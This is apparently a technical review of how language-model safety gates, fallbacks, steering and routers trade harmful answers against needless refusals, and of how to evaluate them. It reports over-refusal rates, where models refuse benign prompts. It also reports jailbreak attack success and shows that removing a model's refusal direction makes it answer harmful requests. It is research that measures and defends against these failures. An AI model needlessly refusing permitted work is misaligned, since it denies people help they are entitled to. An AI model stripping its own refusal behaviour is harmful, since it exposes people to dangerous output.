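Anthropic has since extended the policy to Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and falls back to the less capable Opus 5, which has no biology fallback. Verified life-science organisations can apply for access with more permissive safeguards. Verification provides information about the sender, which even a better text classifier would lack and which is the only way to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who sends exactly the same words.

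### What a fallback saves and what it still costs

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports Vals AI's results for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers had blocked, and 55.56% when those questions were counted as failures. Rerouting the blocked questions instead of refusing them therefore gave users correct answers to about 38% of the whole test.

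Under the cost rule, the threshold falls when the intervention does less harm to benign users. With C_h = 20, C_o = 1, s_B = 0.50, o_B = 0.05 and a fixed refusal as the intervention (s_I = o_I = 1), the cutoff on r is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50 × 20), or about 0.087. Suppose instead that the intervention is another model that refuses no more benign requests than the base model, gives answers worth 0.1 less to a benign user, and has s_I = 0.95 (invented numbers). The added loss on a benign request is then (1 − 0.05) × 0.1, or 0.095, and the cutoff is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.45 × 20), or about 0.010.

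With a fallback, the operator can justify flagging requests at about an eighth of the risk needed to justify a fixed refusal. Each false flag does less damage, but there will be more of them. Severe harms can lower the cutoff much further. If helping with a biological weapon were 20,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, even a fixed refusal would be worthwhile at a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Few classifiers could reliably identify requests below that risk, which helps explain why an operator might block nearly a whole subject.

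The fallback still has drawbacks for a benign user, most obviously a weaker answer. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, but Opus 4.8 on its own passed only 15.8% of the exam.

A single flag can also affect the rest of a conversation. According to Anthropic, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The original request may then trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation, though editing it often helps. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

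Users may have to pay for the blocked request too. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers stop before any output, but not for cybersecurity ones. Its reasons are that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that biology is among the areas where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. If the policy covers virology, that rate leaves out blocked virology questions, because they count as correct detections even when the research is legitimate. Anthropic charges separately for the Opus answer but credits the cost of processing the conversation again.

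Developers who use Claude through its API get no automatic fallback. Until they set one up, a flagged request returns a stop reason and no answer, which is effectively a refusal for their users.

### When the base model refuses by itself

When the base model refuses a benign request and the detector correctly leaves the gate closed, neither a fixed refusal nor a fallback helps. To undo the refusal, a system has to detect it, classify the request as safe, and obtain an answer. RISA attempts this by running the same model again with a guidance prompt.

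Unlike a fixed refusal, the second attempt can fail even when RISA correctly triggers it. Chang and colleagues use ρ for the probability that the second attempt produces an answer, so even a perfect detector would correct only a fraction ρ of the needless refusals.

This table shows how often RISA selected the right correction. XSTest and OR-Bench here contain benign prompts that sound harmful.

| Mistake by the base model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
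|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal, OR-Bench | 22 of 52 | 4 of 8 | 84 of 107 |
| Needless refusal, XSTest | 6 of 20 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Answer to a harmful prompt, HarmBench | 53 of 55 | 92 of 94 | 46 of 48 |

Selection was already much less reliable for needless refusals, and most regenerations then failed. On OR-Bench, RISA chose to regenerate 84 of Qwen3-4B's refusals. With regeneration as the only correction, the refusal rate fell from 55% to 45%, or about 20 of the 200 prompts, so ρ, the share of regenerations that succeeded, was roughly a quarter. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-3B gives about 6 successes from 22 attempts, also about a quarter. These estimates are rough because the percentages are rounded and because RISA recognises refusals by fixed phrases, while a judge model scored the final results.

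The full results cover 800 prompts. Each cell gives the percentage without RISA and then with it.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign prompts refused** | | | |
| OR-Bench | 26 → 24 | 4 → 8 | 55 → 46 |
| XSTest, benign half | 12 → 15 | 4 → 14 | 7 → 13 |
| **Harmful prompts refused** | | | |
| XSTest, harmful half | 81 → 93 | 81 → 96 | 78 → 93 |
| HarmBench | 68 → 90 | 67 → 98 | 77 → 95 |
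| Do-Not-Answer | 63 → 86 | 50 → 94 | 55 → 92 |
| **Attack success** | | | |
| XSTest, harmful half | 1 → 1 | 6 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| HarmBench | 20 → 7 | 29 → 2 | 6 → 1 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

RISA clearly makes these models refuse more harmful prompts. It doesn't reliably reduce over-refusal, which rose on XSTest for every model. Only two of the six changes on benign prompts were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons: over-refusal fell for Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench and rose for Llama on XSTest.

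The rise in refusals also overstates the gain in safety. On Do-Not-Answer, RISA replaced 121 of Llama's answers, and the refusal rate nearly doubled. But attack success was only 3% before RISA, or about 6 harmful answers out of 200, so most of the answers it replaced were already safe by the judges' standard. HarmBench gives better evidence of a safety gain, since attack success fell from 29% to 2% for Llama and from 20% to 7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

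Regeneration accounts for most of the added delay. In a timing test, Qwen3-4B regenerated its responses to 11% of prompts, and its average response took 10% longer. Llama regenerated 1%, and its average response time barely changed.

### Weakening the attention heads behind a false refusal

A designer can change the computation that led the model to refuse instead of asking it to try again. The crudest version removes the refusal direction from the hidden states altogether. When Chang and colleagues did this to Qwen3-4B, refusals on OR-Bench fell from 55% to zero, but attack success on HarmBench rose from 6% to 74%.

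*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims at a smaller target, individual attention heads, which are the separate units that determine how much each token draws on the others. In a question about killing a Python process, the word "process" makes the request harmless. The researchers found that models attend less to such nouns in harmless prompts that sound dangerous than in ordinary or harmful prompts. They suspected that a few heads were linking harmless nouns to refusal.

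To find those heads, they wrote pairs of prompts with the same structure but different target nouns, one harmless and one harmful. For each head, they subtracted its attention to the harmful noun from its attention to the harmless one and averaged the difference over all pairs. The method weakens the heads with the largest averages.

The method, Semantic Routing Calibration, has its own gate. At the first generated token, it computes

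Δ = cos(h₁, refusal) − cos(h₁, request)

where h₁ is the hidden state, "refusal" is a vector built from refusal phrases, and "request" is the average embedding of the user's prompt. If Δ exceeds a threshold, the system multiplies the outputs of the selected heads by a factor below 1.

This gate measures whether the model is about to refuse, not whether the request is harmful, so a correct refusal can also open it. To guard against that, the system also runs the request through the original model with a strict safety prompt. It subtracts the resulting token scores when choosing the first word, which discourages an opening refusal, then blends them back in for the rest of the answer.

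The table compares safety-tuned models before and after the correction, in per cent.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts answered, XSTest | 73 → 83 | 66 → 92 | 79 → 99 |
| Benign prompts answered, OR-Bench | 72 → 87 | 34 → 87 | 59 → 86 |
| Harmful prompts handled safely | 72 → 77 | 95 → 92 | 93 → 90 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 59 → 58 | 71 → 70 | 61 → 60 |

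The reduction in needless refusals is much larger than RISA's, although the models and scoring differ. However, the share of harmful prompts handled unsafely rose from 5% to 8% on Qwen2.5-7B, an increase that is small in percentage points but larger in relative terms.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, and their results suggest that the heads are only part of the explanation. When they weakened the heads on Llama-3-8B without blending in the second copy's scores, the model answered only 70% of OKTest, another benign set, compared with 85% for the uncorrected model and 96% for the full method. Removing the gate and intervening on every prompt left both benign scores unchanged and lowered safety on harmful XSTest prompts by one point. The gate may save computation on ordinary requests, but these results give little evidence that it improves the decisions.

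### Varying the strength of the intervention

A hard switch treats requests with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 completely differently when the threshold is 0.5. *CLEAR* replaces the switch with a dial. The system first processes the prompt with its safety adapter off. A small network reads the hidden states at three layers and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

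where h is the layer's input, W is the base model's weight matrix and ΔW is the change that the adapter makes to it. At g = 0 the base model runs unchanged, at g = 1 the adapter has its full effect, and a doubtful request gets something in between. The value of g stays the same for the whole answer.

| Per cent | Base model | Adapter always on | *CLEAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | |
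| Attack success, HarmBench | 32.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Benign prompts refused, XSTest | 2.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Arithmetic, GSM8K | 75.1 | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Benign prompts refused, XSTest | 4.8 | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Arithmetic, GSM8K | 46.5 | 38.2 | 41.6 |

On Llama, *CLEAR* keeps nearly all the safety of the always-on adapter and most of the base model's arithmetic ability. But it refuses benign requests more often than the base model does on both Llama and Gemma, and twice as often on Gemma. The experiments compare *CLEAR*'s variable-strength adapter with one that is always on, but not with one that the same detector switches fully on or off, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from varying the strength and how much from having a gate at all.

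A gate that varies the adapter's strength continuously depends on the detector as much as one that turns the adapter on or off. Training Gemma's gate with a simpler objective raised over-refusal from 9.6% to 14.4% and attack success from zero to 3.3%. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, g was on average only 0.07 to 0.09 higher for harmful prompts than for safe ones, so safe prompts received almost as much of the adapter as harmful ones. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was 0.24.

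Another way to make the switch less abrupt is to decide from the prompt alone only in clear cases. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, set two thresholds on the prompt's risk score. The system returns a fixed refusal above the upper threshold and lets the base model answer without steering below the lower one. For prompts in between, it starts an answer and scores the risk at each token. Steering switches on after several consecutive high scores and off after several consecutive low ones, so one unusual word doesn't switch it on or off.

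The steering directions come from a sparse autoencoder that the researchers trained to give similar weights to hidden units that tend to be active together. The researchers tested the directions on Llama-3-8B with three gate settings. The safety score is the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of benign prompts refused.

| | No steering | Steering always on | Prompt gate only | Prompt and token gates |
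|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score, JailbreakBench | −8.2 | 61.7 | 69.9 | 78.9 |
| Safety score, HarmBench | −7.9 | 62.5 | 67.9 | 74.1 |
| Safety score, XSTest | −0.2 | 58.6 | 69.4 | 77.3 |
| General knowledge, TriviaQA | 74.6 | 62.6 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Truthfulness, TruthfulQA | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| Arithmetic, GSM8K | 79.4 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 74.7 |

Each gate improves both safety and usefulness. The average loss over the last three rows, compared with no steering, is 11.9 points when steering is always on, 6.0 with the prompt gate and 4.2 with both gates. The token gate helps because it can stop steering once an answer is clearly safe, whereas with the prompt gate alone the system has to steer the whole response.

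The prompt gate still sends some benign questions to the intervention. The GSM8K score fell 4.7 points below the unsteered model's, which implies that the gate flagged some of the arithmetic problems, because the scores would have matched if it had flagged none. Filtering prompts with Llama Guard lowered the GSM8K score by only 1.0 point, but its safety scores were about 20 points lower. The experiment provides little evidence about needless refusals by the base model, because Yeon and colleagues chose a version of Llama without safety training.

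ALTSTEER, Kwon and colleagues' method for steering toward a refusal followed by a constructive alternative, softens the refusal but doesn't change the decision to refuse. Its gate responds to the model's tendency to refuse, so it will probably open for a benign question that the model is about to refuse. The person with the Python question would then get a refusal and a suggestion, which may be more useful than a bare refusal but still isn't the command they asked for.

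## Testing whether routing is better than a fixed choice

A gate is worth having only if it does better than leaving the intervention always off or always on. A fair test therefore compares it with four other systems on the same harmful and benign prompts.

| Comparison | What its difference from the gated system measures |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | Harmful answers that the gate prevents and needless refusals that it adds |
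| Intervention always on | Harm that the detector misses and needless refusals that it avoids |
| Random gate with the same trigger rate | The value of choosing which requests to flag, apart from how many |
| Perfect gate | How much a better detector could still gain |

Bosco and Srinivasan ran the first two comparisons on Falcon-Mamba, with 200 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones in each test. The gated system matched always-on steering at blocking attacks and matched the base model at answering benign prompts, so the gate must have opened on essentially every attack and on no benign prompt. The last row of the table is calculated for a random gate with the same trigger rate, which would open on two thirds of all prompts.

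| | Attack success, dictated opening words | Attack success, fictional framing | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 98.0% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Steering always on | 5.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Gated steering | 5.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Random gate | 36.0% | 40.0% | 61.3% |

The steering provides all the protection here, and the detector prevents the needless refusals. This result is close to a best case, because the benign prompts came from the same source as the detector's training examples. On the harder OR-Bench set, the detector flags many more benign prompts.

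Leaving out benign prompts can make a useless system look excellent. In an earlier version of the work, Bosco and Srinivasan steered the hybrid model Zamba2 on every prompt. Steering at one location reduced attack success from 31.7% to zero, but the model also refused 99% of benign prompts.

### Lowering attack success by firing more often

As an invented example, suppose a test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. The base model answers 40% of the harmful prompts and refuses 5% of the benign ones. The intervention always gives a fixed refusal. Gate A flags 60% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the benign ones. Gate B uses the same detector but also flags a random 30% of the prompts the detector doesn't flag. Assume the base model's rates are the same for flagged and unflagged prompts.

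| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all prompts flagged | 32.0% | 52.4% |
| Attack success | 16.0% | 11.2% |
| Over-refusal | 8.8% | 36.2% |
| Attack success, random gate with the same trigger rate | 27.2% | 19.0% |
| Improvement over the random gate | 11.2 points | 7.8 points |

Gate B cuts attack success by almost a third without using any more information about the requests. The comparison with a random gate shows this, because B beats chance by less than A does. A tester can build the random gate by shuffling the real gate's decisions among the test prompts, which keeps the trigger rate the same.

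### What a perfect gate can and cannot show

A "perfect gate" can mean a detector that flags every harmful request and no benign one, so that the remaining errors come from the intervention and the base model. In a stronger sense, it means a gate that picks the better of the two finished answers to each request.

The stronger version benefits from luck because it chooses after both answers have been generated. Suppose the base model and the intervention each give a harmful answer to a certain request one time in ten, independently. Choosing the better answer afterwards fails only when both are harmful, which happens one time in a hundred, but a gate that decides beforehand fails one time in ten whichever it picks.

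*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) distinguishes three gains for routers that choose among language models: the gain from seeing every outcome, the largest gain possible from the information available beforehand, and the gain a trained router achieves on new examples. Each gain is at least as large as the one after it.

Across eight models and four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, a router with access to every outcome would have been 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. The best router that used only the prompt achieved 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. A better router might extract more from the prompt, so this doesn't prove that prompts contain too little information. But it does make a large gap between a gate and a perfect gate weak evidence that a better detector would close it. These results concern accuracy, so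 the percentages may not hold for harm.

### The best single model, chosen with and without hindsight

The obvious fixed alternative to routing among several models is to send every request to the safest one. How routing compares with this alternative depends on how the tester identifies the safest model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares choosing it on training data, as an operator would have to, with choosing it on the test data.

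Their main test uses results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public set of safety evaluations. The router uses a request's text to estimate how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, then picks the model with the lowest estimate. The requests fall into seven categories, and the researchers held out whole categories for testing. They ran the test with all 44 models and with 200 random pools of two, three and five models. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer. The router's row is calculated from the published differences.

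| Models in the pool | 2 | 3 | 5 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on the test data | 18.7% | 12.8% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Best single model on the training data | 23.0% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Router | 22.3% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 8.2% |

The router has 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points less harm than the model chosen on training data, but 3.6 to 8.2 points more than the model chosen on test data. The last column is zero because, in every group of test requests, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, so no router could do better.

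Choosing the single model with hindsight helps much less when the test requests resemble the training requests. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, the difference between the two single models shrank to 0.3 points for pools of two and 3.0 points for all 44. The router then beat even the model chosen on test data, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. It also predicted much better with random splits than with held-out categories (AUROC 0.856 versus 0.651), because a router that has seen a category can learn which models handle it badly.

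Choosing the single model by its test results makes it look better than one chosen beforehand, for two reasons. First, a model can do well on a small test by luck. If two models each give harmful answers to 20% of requests and a tester tries both on 80 requests, the better-looking one will score about 17.5% on average. For k models and n independent test requests, this effect is at most √(ln k / (2n)) on average. Second, the model that was safest in training may not be safest on new categories, and choosing in hindsight avoids that mistake. In pools of two, choosing by training data picked the wrong model 21% of the time when categories were held out, and each wrong pick added about 20 points of harm. With random splits, the figures were 6% and 4 points.

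### Deferral rate and benefit per deferral

To see where a router's gain or loss comes from, Bhatti and Vaddina look only at the requests that it sends to a different model from the fixed choice. They call this deferral. If ρ is the share of requests deferred and ε is the average reduction in harm on those requests, then

router's harm − fixed choice's harm = −ρ × ε

The equation is exact, because on every other request the two policies use the same model.

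With all 44 models, the router picked the same model as the training-data choice in three of the five test groups. In the other two, it deferred every request and lowered harm by an average of 7.7 points. The deferral rate ρ therefore averages 0.4 over the five groups, and the overall improvement is 0.4 × 7.7 = 3.1 points. If the router is compared with the hindsight choice instead, the average deferral appears to raise harm by 10.2 points.

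The router rarely made a real choice between models for individual requests. Bhatti and Vaddina let it blend its prediction for each request with each model's average:

score for model i = λ × (predicted harm on this request) + (1 − λ) × (average predicted harm)

At λ = 0, the score ignores the request, so the router always picks the same model. Tuning λ on training data with categories held out nearly always gave 0. In the smaller pools, the router used the same model as the fixed choice on every test request in 82% to 91% of cases, and the median difference in harm between the two was zero. Even when the router picked a different model, it almost always used that one model for the whole test group. Its average advantage over the fixed choice therefore came almost entirely from a slightly better way of choosing one model. With random splits, the router used more than one model in at least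 59% of cases.

The same equation applies to a gate if the base model is the fixed choice. For harmful requests, ρ is the share that the detector flags, and ε is the average reduction in harmful answers per flagged request. In the earlier example, gate A flags 640 prompts and prevents 240 harmful answers, or 0.38 per flag. Gate B flags 408 more prompts but prevents only 48 more harmful answers, or 0.12 per extra flag.

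### How far the result applies to a gate

*False Floors* studies routers that choose among models, while a gate switches an intervention on or off. With only two fixed alternatives, a tester who picks the better one after seeing the results is much less likely to pick one that won by luck than with a pool of 44 models. But the same error arises whenever a tester uses test results to set a threshold, a steering strength or the layer that a detector reads, and it then biases the comparison in favour of the gated system.

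A gate also has to be judged on two kinds of error, successful attacks and over-refusals. Bhatti and Vaddina note that when harm is the only measure, randomly mixing models in fixed proportions can't beat the best single model, because the mixture's harm is an average of the models' harm. With a second measure, a mixture can be the best fixed policy. A random gate is such a mixture, so the comparison should include one. In the example with gates A and B, suppose the operator allows at most 10% over-refusal. Leaving the fixed refusal on exceeds that limit, but a random gate can meet it by opening on 5.3% of requests, which lowers attack success from 40% to 37.9%. Gate A lowers it to 16% within the same limit.

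The hindsight effect varied greatly between datasets, and Bhatti and Vaddina limit their conclusions to the benchmarks they measured. They tested seven sets of safety results with pools of two models. Holding out categories clearly increased the effect on three sets according to the statistical test they had chosen in advance, and on four according to a test they added later. The effect was large only on the main HELM set, at 4.5 points, and below 1 point on the others. Much of the HELM result comes from the copyright category. Without that category, the difference between held-out categories and random splits falls from 4.1 points to 1.1.

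Choosing the best single model with hindsight made no difference on LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark for routers, when all 20 models were in the pool. An operator whose requests stay within familiar categories therefore has less reason to worry about bias from choosing with hindsight.

### What a report on a gated system should contain

A reader who wants to judge a gate needs at least five things:

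- the trigger rate for harmful and benign requests separately, which would also expose silent gate inversion;
- attack success and over-refusal for the whole system, at the same threshold and intervention strength;
- the base model's compliance rate on the harmful requests that the detector missed;
- results on categories of harm that nobody used to train the detector or set its threshold;
- a confidence interval for each rate and for each difference between systems.

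The second item prevents attack success from being reported at a strict threshold and over-refusal at a lenient one. The third must be measured separately because Karne found that detectors tend to miss the requests that the base model answers.

The report should give the result for each held-out category as well as the average. Bosco and Srinivasan held out eight categories in turn, and their detector's AUROC averaged 0.95 but fell to 0.78 on discrimination. Results can also depend on how the categories are grouped. When Bhatti and Vaddina tried 200 random groupings of the HELM categories, the loss from not having hindsight in pools of two was usually between 2.6 and 4.5 points.

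Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Bosco and Srinivasan tested gated steering on the RWKV-6 model with 40 prompts and found that it lowered attack success from 47.5% to 27.5%. The 95% intervals, 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap. An interval for the difference on the same prompts would be more informative, since a gate changes nothing on the prompts it doesn't flag.

A tester also learns less about new categories from many prompts in one category than from the same number spread across several. In another test, Bosco and Srinivasan compared two detectors on eight held-out categories, with 15 repetitions for each. Treating all 120 results as independent gives an interval of 0.035 to 0.057 for the difference in AUROC. Treating the category as the unit of analysis widens the interval to 0.013 to 0.080, which is the one they report.

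Choosing the comparator on the test data also makes the standard interval too narrow. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Shihab and colleagues measured a gap of 9.7 points between the best single model and a router that sees every outcome. The standard interval was 6.6 to 13.6 points, but it widened to between 1.6 and 18.1 points when they accounted for picking the best of eight models on the same questions.

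Bhatti and Vaddina recommend that testers state which categories they held out, fix the baseline using training data alone, and report any hindsight comparison separately. They also ask testers to publish the result for every request so others can redo the comparison. They found no published evaluation of safety routing that had done this.

### Errors of the judge

Every rate in such a report depends on a judge, the person or program that labels each answer as harmful or safe. The simplest judge looks for refusal phrases, and its labels can differ sharply from those of a judge model that reads the whole answer. Bosco and Srinivasan removed the refusal direction from RWKV-6's hidden states to see whether the model would answer harmful requests. As a control, they removed a random direction instead. The table gives the share of answers that each judge labeled harmful.

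| | Keyword check | Llama Guard | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed | 28.3% | 54.7% | 60.7% of 28 answers |
| Random direction removed | 0.7% | 32.3% | 5.9% of 17 answers |

In the first row, the keyword check missed about half of the harmful answers that Llama Guard found. It covered only the first 200 characters, and many answers began with an apology before giving the harmful content. In the second row, the keyword check was closer to the human ratings, and Llama Guard probably counted some harmless or broken text as harmful. The human samples are small, but they suggest neither automatic judge was reliable in both conditions.

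Llama Guard did better on Falcon-Mamba's answers. It agreed with the two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and in all five disagreements it labelled the answer harmful while the raters labelled it safe. Such errors make a defence look slightly worse than it is. The RWKV-6 results show that a judge checked on one model may not be as accurate on another.

Changing the judge can change the conclusion as well as the rates. In the 44-model HELM test, the two single models differed by 11.3 points when Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either of two judge models labeled it harmful. The difference was 1.2 points with the GPT judge alone and 9.2 points with the Llama judge alone.

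A judge trained on the same data as the detector is likely to overlook the same kinds of harm. Suppose the base model gives 200 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The detector flags the requests behind 140 of those answers, and a fixed refusal replaces them. That leaves 60 harmful answers, a true reduction of 70%.

| | Harmful answers without the gate | With the gate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
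| True number | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| Independent judge, finds 90% of all harmful answers | 180 | 54 | 70% |
| Related judge, finds 90% where the detector flags the request and 40% where it misses | 150 | 24 | 84% |

The independent judge undercounts harmful answers but still measures the relative reduction correctly, because it misses the same share with and without the gate. The related judge overstates the gate's benefit, because most of the harmful answers that this judge misses are ones the detector also missed. The risk of overstatement is greatest when the same guard model is used as both detector and judge.

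A similar doubt arises when a model grades its own answers. In one dataset that Bhatti and Vaddina used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged attacks on itself and on four other models. It recorded attack success rates of 26.3% for itself and 57.5% for the others, but the data can't show whether it was safer or graded itself more leniently. For a gated system, the most useful check is to have people label a sample of answers to harmful requests that the detector missed, because a related judge is least reliable on those answers.
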